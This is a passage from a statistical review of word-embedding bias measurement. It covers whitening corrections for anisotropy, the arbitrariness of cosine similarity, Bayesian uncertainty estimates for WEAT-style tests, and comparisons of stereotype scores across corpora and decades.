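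Strong directions unrelated to gender can overwhelm associations that have become tiny. Suppose that the male attribute words score 0.02 higher than the female ones along some such direction, perhaps one related to formality. The occupations also differ along it: −0.02 for "engineer", −0.01 for "pilot", 0.02 for "nurse" and 0.01 for "librarian". Multiplying these numbers by 0.02 gives what the direction adds to each association:

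| Word | Gender association, shrunk by 0.003 | Added by the other direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.00030 | −0.00040 | −0.00010 |
| pilot | 0.00018 | −0.00020 | −0.00002 |
| nurse | −0.00036 | 0.00040 | 0.00004 |
| librarian | −0.00012 | 0.00020 | 0.00008 |

The effect size changes from 1.86 to −1.77. In an uncrowded model, where "engineer" scores 0.10, adding −0.0004 would make no visible difference. The example is invented, but correcting the vector space changes the sign of several of GPT-2's real scores.

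### A warning light

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, proposed a way to detect such models, though not to correct them. They calculate the association test at three levels. Level 1 is the usual effect size. Level 2 gives each target list its own effect size, which would show that the shifted occupation model leans male on both lists. Level 3 measures how close each target list is to each attribute list, before any subtraction. In the basic version of GPT-2, they found cosines close to 1 even between arbitrary words, a sign that effect sizes from that model may be unreliable.

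Level 3 takes almost no extra work. It is a good warning for per-word associations and SAME, which shrink as the mean cosine rises, but it is less dependable for d, because a high mean cosine doesn't show whether the distortion is uneven. In the 2026 study, correcting the space changed d by an average of 0.45 in word2vec, the least crowded model, and 0.42 in RoBERTa, the second most crowded.

### ZCA whitening, step by step

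The correction that Ono and colleagues propose is whitening, a linear transformation that gives a set of vectors zero mean and equal variance in every direction. They use a version called ZCA, short for "zero-phase component analysis":

1. Feed up to 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text into the model and collect the resulting vectors.
2. Calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.
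3. Find the directions along which the vectors vary independently, and the variance λ along each. In matrix form, Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions and Λ holds the variances.
4. Subtract μ from the vector of every word in the bias test.
5. Divide the result's component along each direction by √(λ + 0.001), then return to the original coordinates. The small constant prevents division by almost nothing.
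6. Calculate d and the p-value from the new vectors in the usual way.

In a space with mean 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, two words at (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.88 because both have a large first component. Whitening divides the first component by 2 and the second by 0.5, which moves the words to (1, 1) and (1, −1) and lowers their cosine to 0. The difference in the second component now affects the cosine as much as the match in the first. If the second component held only noise, though, whitening would have amplified that noise.

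Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it moves the vectors less than any other whitening method. This choice does not affect cosine scores, because any two exact whitening transformations of the same data differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine unchanged. Evidence about other kinds of whitening therefore applies to ZCA too.

### Ten tests on seven models

After whitening, the mean cosine between random vectors was between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models. A mean near zero is almost guaranteed, since the method removes the mean of very similar samples. It does not show whether the new cosines measure meaning better, which Ono and colleagues tested on three benchmarks that compare cosines with human judgements of similarity.

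GPT-2 had the most crowded vectors and gained the most from the correction. Its rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.263 to 0.620 on WordSim-353, a list of word pairs, and from 0.097 to 0.411 on the stricter SimLex-999. BERT, RoBERTa and GloVe also improved on both lists. Word2vec got slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other, and the contrastive models showed no significant change on either. On STS-B, which uses whole sentences, BERT, word2vec and both contrastive models got worse. Of the 21 comparisons, 11 were significant improvements and five significant declines.

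They then ran the ten standard WEAT tests on each model before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. The number of significant results fell only from 44 to 42, so whitening mostly changed which associations the tests detected.

A change in statistical significance can be trivial. Contrastive BERT's association of mental illness with temporary words became significant when its p-value fell from 0.052 to 0.002. Results classed as stable can also change a lot. GPT-2's maths–arts score went from −0.58 to 0.69 and its science–arts score from −0.54 to 0.81, but both count as stable because neither was significant before or after.

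Six of GPT-2's ten scores changed sign, although one had started at almost 0. The most informative reversal was in the test with musical instruments and weapons. Before whitening, d was −0.87, which means that weapons were more strongly associated with pleasant words than instruments were. The one-sided p-value of 0.9993 counts as "not significant", but a test in the other direction would have given strong evidence for this implausible preference. After whitening, d was 1.05, which favors instruments.

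The instruments and weapons test and the flowers and insects test work as controls, because nearly everyone agrees on the answers. Before whitening, 10 of the 14 control results were significant in the expected direction, and afterwards 13 were. This is the study's best evidence that whitening repairs d, because the controls, unlike the benchmarks, use the same formula as the bias tests. The exception is contrastive RoBERTa, where whitening removed a correct result by lowering the score for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15.

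Eight of the 12 results that lost significance after whitening came from the three race tests. They were 47 per cent of the 17 race results that had been significant, compared with 15 per cent of the other 27 results. All three of BERT's race results lost significance. The eight losses are not all independent, since two of the race tests use the same names with different lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

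Ono and colleagues don't know why the losses are concentrated there, but suggest that names may lie differently in relation to a model's strongest directions. If those directions reflect something other than race, such as how common a name is, the original scores were too high. But a strong direction could also reflect real prejudice in the text, and whitening would then shrink a genuine association. There is no control test for race with an agreed answer, so these results don't show which explanation is right. Ono and colleagues rightly warn against citing the lost results as evidence that models are less biased than people thought.

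### Whether the models agree more afterwards

If differences in geometry were the main reason why models disagree, their scores should move closer together after whitening. The study's appendix gives all 140 effect sizes, so this is easy to check. The table shows the standard deviation of d across the seven models:

| Test | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 0.42 | 0.08 |
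| Instruments, weapons | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| White and Black American names | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Names from the job experiment | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Same names, shorter attribute lists | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Maths, arts | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Science, arts | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Mental and physical illness | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Young and old people's names | 0.52 | 0.42 |
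| Average | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The average falls by a quarter. The seven scores for flowers and insects agree closely after whitening, all falling between 1.10 and 1.32. But much of the improvement comes from the two control tests. For the eight tests about people, the average falls only from 0.53 to 0.47. GPT-2 also accounts for a good part of the improvement. Without that model, the average over all ten tests falls from 0.46 to 0.39.

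A perfect correction would still leave some disagreement between the models, because they learned from different texts and some probably do contain stronger stereotypes than others. The disagreement on the illness test looks more like a failure of the correction, since RoBERTa and its contrastive version end up with negative scores (−0.47 and −0.78) while the other five models score between 0.83 and 1.55. The test has only six words per target list, so its scores are especially easy to disturb.

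Averaging d over the eight tests about people shows what a buyer who wanted the least biased model would have seen:

| Model | Average d before | Average d after | Average change in d over all ten tests, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| word2vec | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| BERT | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Contrastive RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Contrastive BERT | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
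| RoBERTa | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

GloVe has the highest average both before and after whitening, and RoBERTa and GPT-2 have the two lowest. But whitening shrinks the gap between the highest and lowest averages from 0.78 to 0.33 and changes the order in the middle. The rankings are less stable on single tests. Seven models form 21 pairs, which gives 210 comparisons over the ten tests. Whitening reverses which model has the higher d in 78 of them (37 per cent), whereas shuffling the models at random would reverse about half.

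Whitening also does not remove the effect of dimension on cosines. Even in a perfectly even space, random cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√n in n dimensions, which is 0.100 for this GloVe model, 0.058 for word2vec and 0.036 for the others. Ono and colleagues measured 0.113, 0.067 and 0.041 to 0.048, respectively, after whitening. A cosine of 0.10 is therefore ordinary in GloVe but unusual in BERT, so comparisons of whitened per-word associations or SAME scores still have to allow for dimension. The effect size is less affected because it already adjusts for spread.

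### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary choice

There is a more basic reason to distrust uncorrected cosines, even in models with little crowding. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommendation models, which learn one vector for each user and one for each item. The models' predictions depend only on the dot products between user and item vectors. Doubling every item vector along one dimension and halving every user vector along the same dimension leaves those dot products unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

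Word2vec has the same structure, with word vectors in place of items and a second set of "context" vectors in place of users. Suppose "nurse" is at (1, 1), "he" at (1, 0) and "she" at (0, 1). The cosine of "nurse" with each pronoun is 0.71, so its association is 0. Doubling the first dimension moves the words to (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The cosines become 0.89 and 0.45, and "nurse" now leans male by 0.45. Doubling the second dimension instead makes it lean female by 0.45. Both versions fit the training text as well as the original if the same dimension of the context vectors is halved.

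Steck and colleagues show that whether cosines are arbitrary depends on the training objective. One common objective penalizes only the size of the dot products, which leaves the cosines arbitrary. In an extreme case, a rescaling that this objective permits gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Another objective penalizes the two sets of vectors separately, which fixes the scaling, but they leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity. In their simulated data, with 1,000 items in five known clusters, reasonable choices of scaling produced very different patterns of similarity.

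Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, had already made a more general form of this argument for word2vec and GloVe. Any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors is permissible if the context vectors change to match, including transformations that change the angles between dimensions. Rotations and uniform scaling leave cosines unchanged, but in 300 dimensions there are still 45,149 independent ways to change them. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the same freedom for word2vec and holds some of the vectors fixed so that different solutions can be compared directly.

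Training doesn't arrive at one of these solutions at random. When Carrington and colleagues applied 1,000 random transformations to a GloVe model, most of the transformed models matched human similarity ratings less well than the original. The close match between GloVe and word2vec on the gender associations of occupations would also be very unlikely if each method produced an arbitrary scaling. The argument therefore doesn't make existing scores meaningless, but it does mean that two models can fit a text equally well and still differ in measured bias, even though nothing in the text explains the difference.

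*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies with the training, not the cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, stretching a dimension breaks that rule, so the freedom to rescale dimensions disappears. The printed proof has a gap, because stretching one dimension and shrinking another can leave a particular vector's length unchanged. But this can't preserve the length of every vector in a vocabulary unless the vectors have a very special arrangement, so the conclusion stands.

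The reply applies to modern sentence-embedding models, many of which are trained this way. It doesn't apply to word2vec or GloVe, and Bouhsine concedes that scaling their vectors to length 1 after training comes too late. Even a well-defined cosine may not be comparable across models. Contrastive training compares vectors of length 1, yet the two contrastive models still had mean cosines of 0.386 and 0.475.

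Whitening removes the arbitrary choice completely, which may be a better argument for it than crowding is. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix C changes their mean to Cμ and their covariance matrix to CΣCᵀ. Whitening with these new values gives the same vectors as whitening the originals, apart from a rotation or reflection, so all cosines are the same. This assumes the same reference words and no added constant in step 5. In the "nurse" example, whitening would undo either stretch.

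Carrington and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with nearly the same condition, which amounts to whitening without subtracting the mean. They call this choice mathematically natural but not necessarily the best. In their benchmarks, GloVe's rank correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.641 on WordSim-353 and from 0.371 to 0.402 on SimLex-999. Word2vec's fell from 0.700 to 0.645 on WordSim-353 and rose from 0.441 to 0.475 on SimLex-999. Ono and colleagues found changes in the same directions for both methods on both lists. Whitening therefore gives everyone the same answer, but it does not clearly make that answer more accurate for word2vec.

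### How much to correct

Whitening is the strongest of several corrections. The weakest, which Ethayarajh used in 2019, subtracts the average cosine of random words from each measurement. This helps with raw similarities but doesn't change the per-word association or d, because the constant cancels in both.

Removing only the mean vector lies between the two. In the simple model with one shared component, subtracting the mean leaves only the remainders, which restores the original cosines exactly. In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) tested a similar method, which removes each vector's component along the mean direction, on 38 sentence-embedding models. Performance on classification tasks clearly improved in 29 models and clearly declined in none. They had deliberately added models with a large mean vector, so the share that benefits would probably be lower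 in other samples of models.

On five of the models they also tried full whitening, and it made every one of them worse:

| Model | Mean direction removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|
| E5 (large) | +0.62 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake | +0.69 | −0.64 |
| BGE | +0.23 | −1.79 |
| Nomic | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM | −0.05 | −0.64 |

The figures are changes in the average benchmark score, in percentage points. E5 was the most crowded of the five, with a mean vector of length 0.85 (a mean cosine of about 0.72), yet whitening hurt it most, so severe crowding isn't a sufficient reason to whiten. Ren and colleagues think that some of the unevenness holds useful structure. Their result is consistent with the 2026 study, in which both contrastive models' scores fell on the sentence benchmark. Whitening seems to help language models that weren't trained for similarity, such as GPT-2, and to harm models that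 were.

The result of whitening also depends on how words are weighted when computing the mean and variance. Ordinary whitening weights all words equally, so "skookum" has as much influence as "the", and most words in a vocabulary are rare. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) instead weighted each word by how often it occurs. On the STS-B benchmark (here out of 100), ordinary whitening raised GloVe's score from 46.2 to 52.2, while the weighted version raised it to 66.9. For word2vec, ordinary whitening lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.0, while the weighted version raised it to 66.5. Weights that affect similarity this much could easily affect bias scores too.

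Ono and colleagues computed the whitening from equally weighted vocabulary entries for word2vec and GloVe but from sentences for the other five models, so the seven models didn't receive quite the same correction. There was good reason to use sentences, since isolated words are unusual input for those five models. But the whitening then equalizes the variance of sentence vectors, while the bias tests use word vectors averaged over up to 20 sentences, so the variance of those word vectors may still be uneven.

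They acknowledge that a different reference text might change the results, that seven models are few, and that they didn't vary the constant of 0.001. They didn't test whether whitened scores predict human associations or the behaviour of finished systems better than the original scores do. The study also doesn't include WEAT scores with only the mean removed, which would show how many of the 22 changes in significance require full whitening.

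They advise reporting whitened scores alongside the original ones instead of replacing them. Readers comparing models can then check whether the same model scores higher both times. On career and family, word2vec's d is higher than GPT-2's by 1.59 before whitening and by 1.22 after. On maths and arts, word2vec's d is 1.55 higher before whitening but 0.60 lower after, so the claim that word2vec has the stronger stereotype holds only for the original vectors.

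## The case for replacing single scores with estimates that carry uncertainty

With or without whitening, each model gets one number per test, and Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to relying on a single number. They argue that averaging the cosines before testing them hides how much they vary, and that the word lists (often 5 to 50 words) are too short to justify the confidence people place in the result. Without neutral words for comparison, nobody knows what score an unbiased list would get. They propose estimating bias from the individual cosine distances and reporting a range of plausible values.

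### What an average hides

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's main example is the debiasing experiment on Reddit posts, in which MAC for religion rose from 0.859 to 0.934. A MAC of 0.859 means that religious words such as "mosque" had an average cosine similarity of 0.141 with stereotypes such as "greedy". They ask why such a small similarity counts as bias, and whether the rise of 0.075 means anything.

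The religion data contain 165 pairs, made from 15 target words and 11 attributes. In a sample of 15 pairs that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print, the distances run from 0.45 to 1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Five of them are above 1, the distance that unrelated words are supposed to have. The average moved by only about a third of that standard deviation.

The distances still very probably rose. Manzini and colleagues compared the same words before and after treatment with a paired t-test, which cancels out differences between word pairs, and got p-values of 0.007 for soft debiasing and about 0.0000015 for hard debiasing. But the experiment had no control words. If the distance from "mosque" to a neutral word like "table" also rose by 0.075, the treatment just spread the vectors out, but if that distance didn't change, the treatment affected stereotypes specifically.

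Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added two control lists, one of neutral words and one of words about people that carry no religious stereotype. They needed the second list because any word about human activity may be closer to "priest" than a word like "table" is. When they plotted the individual cosines, a high proportion of even the control words lay beyond 0.141, the value that had counted as a sign of bias.

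This is a good reason to distrust 0 as the baseline, but it compares single pairs with an average. Suppose the neutral cosines have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.08, roughly what Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak measured for large samples of neutral words. Then 22 per cent of neutral pairs exceed 0.141, although their average is well below it. The useful comparison is between the two averages, allowing for the uncertainty in each.

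The plots for individual words show differences that are lost when MAC averages the words into a single score of 0.859. For "muslim", the closest attributes tend to be the Muslim stereotypes, followed by stereotypes of other religions and then the control words. For "priest", the closest attributes are ordinary words about people, and the rest follow no clear pattern.

### A model of the individual distances

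Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model. It takes each cosine distance as one observation and sorts the attribute words into four kinds:

- **associated**: stereotypes of the target word's own group, such as "uneducated" for "muslim" in the study's lists
- **different**: stereotypes of another group
- **human**: words about people that carry no stereotype
- **neutral**: words unrelated to the subject

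In simplified notation, the distance between target word w and an attribute of kind k is

distance = M(k) + u(w, k) + noise

M(k) is the overall average for that kind of attribute, and u(w, k) is how far the word w departs from it. The analyst gives each unknown a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. The calculation returns a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Bias is then estimated as a contrast, such as the average distance to neutral words minus the average distance to associated words, with an interval showing its uncertainty.

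The model is hierarchical because the estimates for individual words inform one another. With 11 attributes in three lists, each religious word has only three or four associated attributes, so one odd attribute can distort its average. The model pulls such averages towards the overall average. Suppose the overall distance is 0.86, target words typically differ from it by 0.05, and single distances vary by 0.20 around a word's own average. A word with four associated attributes and a raw average of 0.70 gets an estimate of about 0.83, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 0.92. If the same raw average came from 16 attributes, the estimate would be 0.78, because an average based on more attributes has more weight.

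Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the method to the religion, gender and race lists in Google News, GloVe and Reddit embeddings, and to the Reddit embedding after debiasing. Their results were more complicated than the single scores suggest. The human list matters for a word like "priest". Its closest attributes are ordinary words about people, so a short distance to a stereotype is weak evidence of bias.

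Intervals can be classical or Bayesian. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) constructs classical confidence intervals for how unequally classifiers treat groups, and concludes that common test sets need to be much larger. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak chose Bayesian methods because the word lists are short and they wanted to make many estimates at once. But with three or four attributes per word, the result can depend noticeably on the prior, so the analysis is worth repeating with a different prior.

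### A simulation that overstates the problem

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated words with no bias to show that WEAT produces false confidence. They took two target lists and two attribute lists of eight words each, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 cosines, and drew every cosine independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08. They report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 such samples had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27, the value in an example they had examined closely.

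That figure can't be right for the simulation they describe. With eight independent, normally distributed associations in each list, d is the ordinary t statistic in another form:

d = 2t / √(t² + 14)

The 14 is the number of target words minus two. A d of 1.27 corresponds to a t of 3.08, and only 0.8 per cent of unbiased samples have a t that far from 0 in either direction. The share is 0.6 per cent if the standard deviation is calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. Thirty-eight per cent of samples reach an effect size of about 0.47.

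The plotted scores also extend beyond 2, which is impossible for d with lists of equal length. The error is probably in the denominator. One guess is that the scores were divided by the standard error (the standard deviation over √8) instead of the standard deviation, which would put close to 40 per cent of samples beyond 1.27 and allow scores up to 5.7. The example itself looks correctly calculated. Its test statistic of 0.39 implies a gap of 0.049 between the list means, and dividing this by 1.27 gives a standard deviation of 0.038, close to the expected 0.04.

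Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also tested the example's raw cosines and saw little reason to suspect bias. The two target lists differed in their similarity to the A words (p = 0.02) but not clearly in their similarity to the B words (p = 0.22). However, WEAT measures the difference between these two comparisons, which in the same data is 0.049 with a standard error of 0.02 (p of about 0.015). The raw cosines and the averages therefore both show that the sample is unusual, which is expected because Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak picked it for being unusual.

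Averaging first therefore doesn't create false confidence when the cosines are independent, but it does make the effect size, d, look bigger. The gap of 0.049 is 0.6 standard deviations of the raw cosines but 1.27 standard deviations of the averages. Longer attribute lists increase d further because they average away more noise. If the true gap were 0.049 in both cases and all other variation were noise, d would be about 1.0 with eight attribute words per list and about 1.5 with 25.

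### What the permutation test holds fixed

The objection to WEAT's p-values still applies in another form. Caliskan and colleagues describe the permutation test as rearranging the attribute words, but their formula regroups the target words and leaves the attribute lists unchanged. A low p-value from that formula means that few other ways of dividing these target words would separate them as well along the particular direction from attribute list B to attribute list A. It doesn't measure how the result would change with other words for "pleasant" or "male".

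Regrouping also treats the targets as interchangeable, though the words in real lists rarely are. All the associations use the same attribute words, so any quirk of those words affects similar targets in the same way. For example, if the "pleasant" words are slightly related to plants, every flower word will score as more pleasant.

A calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Replace the direction between the attribute lists with one chosen at random, so that it has no meaning. If words on the same target list have an average cosine of r, words on different lists have one of q, and each list has n words, then t varies more widely than it would for independent words by a factor of

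√(1 + n(r − q)/(1 − r))

For two lists of eight words with q = 0.2, this has the following consequences:

| Average cosine within a list (r) | Random directions with d beyond ±1.27 | Random directions significant at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 13% | about 28% |
| 0.6 | 32% | about 49% |

(The last column assumes a two-sided permutation test and treats it as equivalent to a t-test, which is close enough here.)

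With closely related targets, such as eight words for sciences against eight for arts, large effect sizes from meaningless directions could be nearly as common as Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak claimed, because the words are similar to each other. Their simulation leaves out this similarity by using independent cosines. The random rotations that Swinger and colleagues used account for it.

Another remedy is to shuffle the attributes. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) measures how close images of male and female faces are to descriptions of occupations and activities. It then pools the faces, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the scores. This gives the average absolute bias that would appear without real gender structure. The same check works for word embeddings, with "he" and "she" words in place of faces, and it covers the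 part of the problem that WEAT's formula leaves out. However, it is a test against chance and doesn't give the range of biases compatible with the data.

### Words as a sample

Psychologists have long asked whether to count the choice of words as a source of uncertainty. In a discrimination experiment with more than 250,000 participants, researchers sent emails under ten names, some typical of Black and some of white Americans. They found that people were less likely to answer the Black senders, with a p-value below 0.0001. Mitterer (2022), in *A “names-as-fixed-effect fallacy” in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, reanalysed the results with a model that treats the names as a sample from all the names the researchers might have used. The p-value rose to 0.087 for the general public and was 0.155 for elected officials.

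The huge number of participants didn't help because response rates varied between names within the same group, with a standard deviation of 0.09 on the model's scale. The two groups were 0.108 apart. With five names in each group, this variation alone gives the difference a standard error of 0.09 × √(2/5) = 0.057, which can be reduced only by adding names, not participants. As Mitterer notes, the result doesn't prove that there was no discrimination, only that ten names were too few to establish it.

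Word embeddings have the same structure. A corpus of 840 billion words makes the vectors for eight attribute words very precise, but there are still only eight words. WEAT took most of its lists from the Implicit Association Test. According to *Modeling stimulus variation in three common implicit attitude tasks* (Wolsiefer, Westfall and Judd, 2016), researchers using that test had not applied advice from psycholinguistics to treat such items as a random sample.

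Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's approach accounts for some of the dependence between word pairs. Its hierarchy over target words lets "muslim" and "priest" differ, but it doesn't allow for an attribute word like "greedy" being unusual in its distance to every target. If the 165 religion pairs were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.20, their overall average would have a standard error of 0.016. If part of that 0.20 comes from differences between attribute words, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error is 0.033, about double. Adding a term to the model for each attribute word would account for these differences.

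Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, use a related statistical model to compare seven language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Their score is the probability of a gendered word in a sentence, relative to its probability when the trait or occupation is hidden. The statistical model has terms for each sentence template and trait word, and gives more weight to sentences that the language model finds natural. They also report the share of variation in the scores that gender explains.

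The first tests repeated earlier studies of BERT. For 20 occupations dominated by men, the male lean was 1.00, compared with 0.99 in the original study, and gender explained half of the variation. For 20 occupations dominated by women, the female lean was 0.83, compared with 1.18 originally. For 104 gender-neutral nouns, the lean was statistically significant, but gender explained only 6 per cent of the variation. In the new tests on personality and character, the large version of RoBERTa showed the most gender bias, while ALBERT counted as unbiased.

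This clearly improves on ranking raw averages, but Shrestha and colleagues let the average score, but not the gender gap, vary across templates and trait words. Their model also has no term for the 94 pairs of gendered words. Its uncertainty estimates are therefore probably too small for claims about other traits or other words for men and women.

Resampling the word lists is a simpler option. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* resamples them 1,000 times for each year to get 95 per cent intervals, and r-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024) offers a similar option alongside the permutation test. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak warn that the intervals are too narrow when the lists are short. For the average of eight words, the usual resampling method gives an interval about a fifth narrower than the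 standard t interval.

### Uncertainty in the vectors themselves

All these methods treat the word vectors as fixed. But a word that occurs 50 times in a corpus has a less certain position than one that occurs 50,000 times. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate that uncertainty for GloVe.

GloVe fits vectors so that their dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. With the context vectors held fixed, finding the vector for "nurse" is an ordinary regression, with one observation for each word that occurs near "nurse". Vallebueno and colleagues use the errors from this regression to estimate a distribution of plausible vectors for the word. They can then draw many versions of each word's vector and recalculate d for each draw, which is much faster than retraining the model.

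In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, the career–family test had a higher d than either the maths–arts or the science–arts test. The difference from maths–arts was well beyond the uncertainty in the vectors (p < 0.001), but the difference from science–arts wasn't (p = 0.11). The scores alone therefore don't justify ranking the career–family stereotype above the science–arts one.

These intervals assume fixed word lists, documents, training settings and context vectors. The method also works only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vector has dimensions. In a corpus of *New York Times* articles, such words make up 36 per cent of the vocabulary at 300 dimensions and 96 per cent at 50.

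The uncertainties that matter depend on the claim. The cosines in a finished model are exact, so a company that wants to know how its model treats 20 particular job titles needs no interval for them. A claim about occupations in general needs an interval that accounts for the choice of words, and a claim about the language of a period needs one that also accounts for uncertainty in the vectors. Published comparisons nearly always make these broader claims.

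### An interval for the difference between two models

To compare two models this way, an analyst would use the same targets, attributes and control words in both, estimate the bias contrast in each and then calculate an interval for the difference. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap isn't enough. Suppose the contrast is 0.10 in one model and 0.05 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.03. The separate 95 per cent intervals are 0.04 to 0.16 and −0.01 to 0.11, which overlap considerably. If the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from −0.03 to 0.13. But an attribute word with an odd meaning will often be odd in both models, so the errors may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.7, the interval would run from 0.005 to 0.095, which excludes 0. Fitting both models together accounts for this correlation automatically.

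Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, compared the Direct Bias of 200-dimensional GloVe models trained on different Reddit forums, resampling both the gender words and the neutral words. The politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation due to the word lists (p > 0.5). The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by a margin that word choice could hardly explain (p < 0.001).

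In the same study, the Direct Bias fell steeply as the number of dimensions grew, and in one case whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored higher depended on the dimension. Choosing different words had a small effect by comparison, so an interval based only on the words would have left out the larger source of variation. Mirzaev and colleagues recommend comparing corpora only under the same training settings, and reporting those settings.

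Anisotropy causes the same problem in comparisons between models. In the simple model of crowding, the same stereotype scored 0.094 in word2vec and 0.018 in BERT, and the difference of 0.076 comes entirely from geometry. Longer word lists would narrow the interval around 0.076 but would not move the difference closer to 0.

Neutral control words can partly correct for differences between models. An analyst could divide each model's contrast by the standard deviation of its neutral words' cosines. Uniform crowding of the vectors shrinks both by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Unlike d, the ratio would fall if a debiasing method halved the stereotyped associations and left the neutral words unchanged. It wouldn't help with a model like GPT-2, where strong directions unrelated to gender can reverse the sign of an association. The uncertainty interval could then be narrow and still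 lie entirely on the wrong side of 0.

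## Comparing corpora: word frequency, corpus size and change over time

Researchers who compare corpora try to keep everything else fixed by training the same kind of model on each corpus and using the same word lists. But corpora also differ in size and word frequency, and both can change a bias score even when the texts describe men and women in the same way.

### A century of stereotypes and the census

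The best evidence that scores can track real change comes from Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. They used ready-made word2vec models for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American English texts and Google Books. Their score uses distances instead of cosines. If m is the average vector of the male words and f the average vector of the female words, a target word w scores

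‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

A positive score means that the word is closer to the female words. (The article describes the subtraction the other way round, but its results follow this version.) They then compared the scores with census data and with old surveys of stereotypes:

| Compared with | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations in 2015 (Google News model) | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Women's share of occupations, each decade from 1910 to 1990 | at least 0.123 | at least 0.35 |
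| Hispanic share of occupations (Google News model) | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations (Google News model) | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| Ratings of adjectives as masculine or feminine, 1977 and 1990 | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
| Students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| Change in those stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 | 0.472 | 0.69 |

The last row matters most for comparisons over time, because it compares changes in the models with changes in survey answers. Surveys at Princeton asked students in 1933 and 1969 which traits they associated with Chinese people. Traits that students mentioned more often in 1969 than in 1933 also tended to move closer to Chinese surnames in the models. But judging by the p-value of 0.014, the test used only about 12 traits, so the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

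Garg and colleagues also argue that a given score means roughly the same thing in every decade. A single regression line for all decades explained 24 per cent of the variation in women's share of occupations, and allowing each decade its own level raised this only to 30 per cent. But the appendix to the preprint by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) gives a separate slope for each decade, which falls from 47.3 in 1910 to 21.5 in 1990. By these slopes, if one occupation scored 0.05 higher than another, the odds that a worker in it was a woman were 10.7 times as high in 1910 and 2.9 times as high in 1990. The individual slopes are imprecise, but the downward trend over all nine decades is about 2.3 standard errors from zero (if the decades are treated as independent). Part of the fall may reflect occupations becoming more mixed. Either way, a score can't be converted into a percentage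 of women without knowing the decade.

The fit also varies between models. In two GloVe models, r² for women's share of occupations was 0.127 and 0.085. One of these was trained on Common Crawl, like the model in which Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 (an r² of 0.81). The two studies used different occupations and formulas, and those choices evidently affect the fit a great deal.

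Garg and colleagues checked their formula against a cosine version, and the two correlated at 0.97 or more in the cases they list. But a correlation ignores anything that shifts every word by the same amount. For target vectors of length 1, the difference between the squared distances is

‖m‖² − ‖f‖² + 2w · (f − m)

The first two terms are the same for every occupation. If the female words are more scattered in one decade, their average vector is shorter, and every occupation's score shifts towards women (unless the averages are rescaled to length 1). This doesn't affect the ranking of occupations within a decade, but it can affect the trend in the average score over time.

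### Scores from shuffled text

In every decade's model, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words. Garg and colleagues interpret this as an additional bias against women, but word frequency could produce the same pattern.

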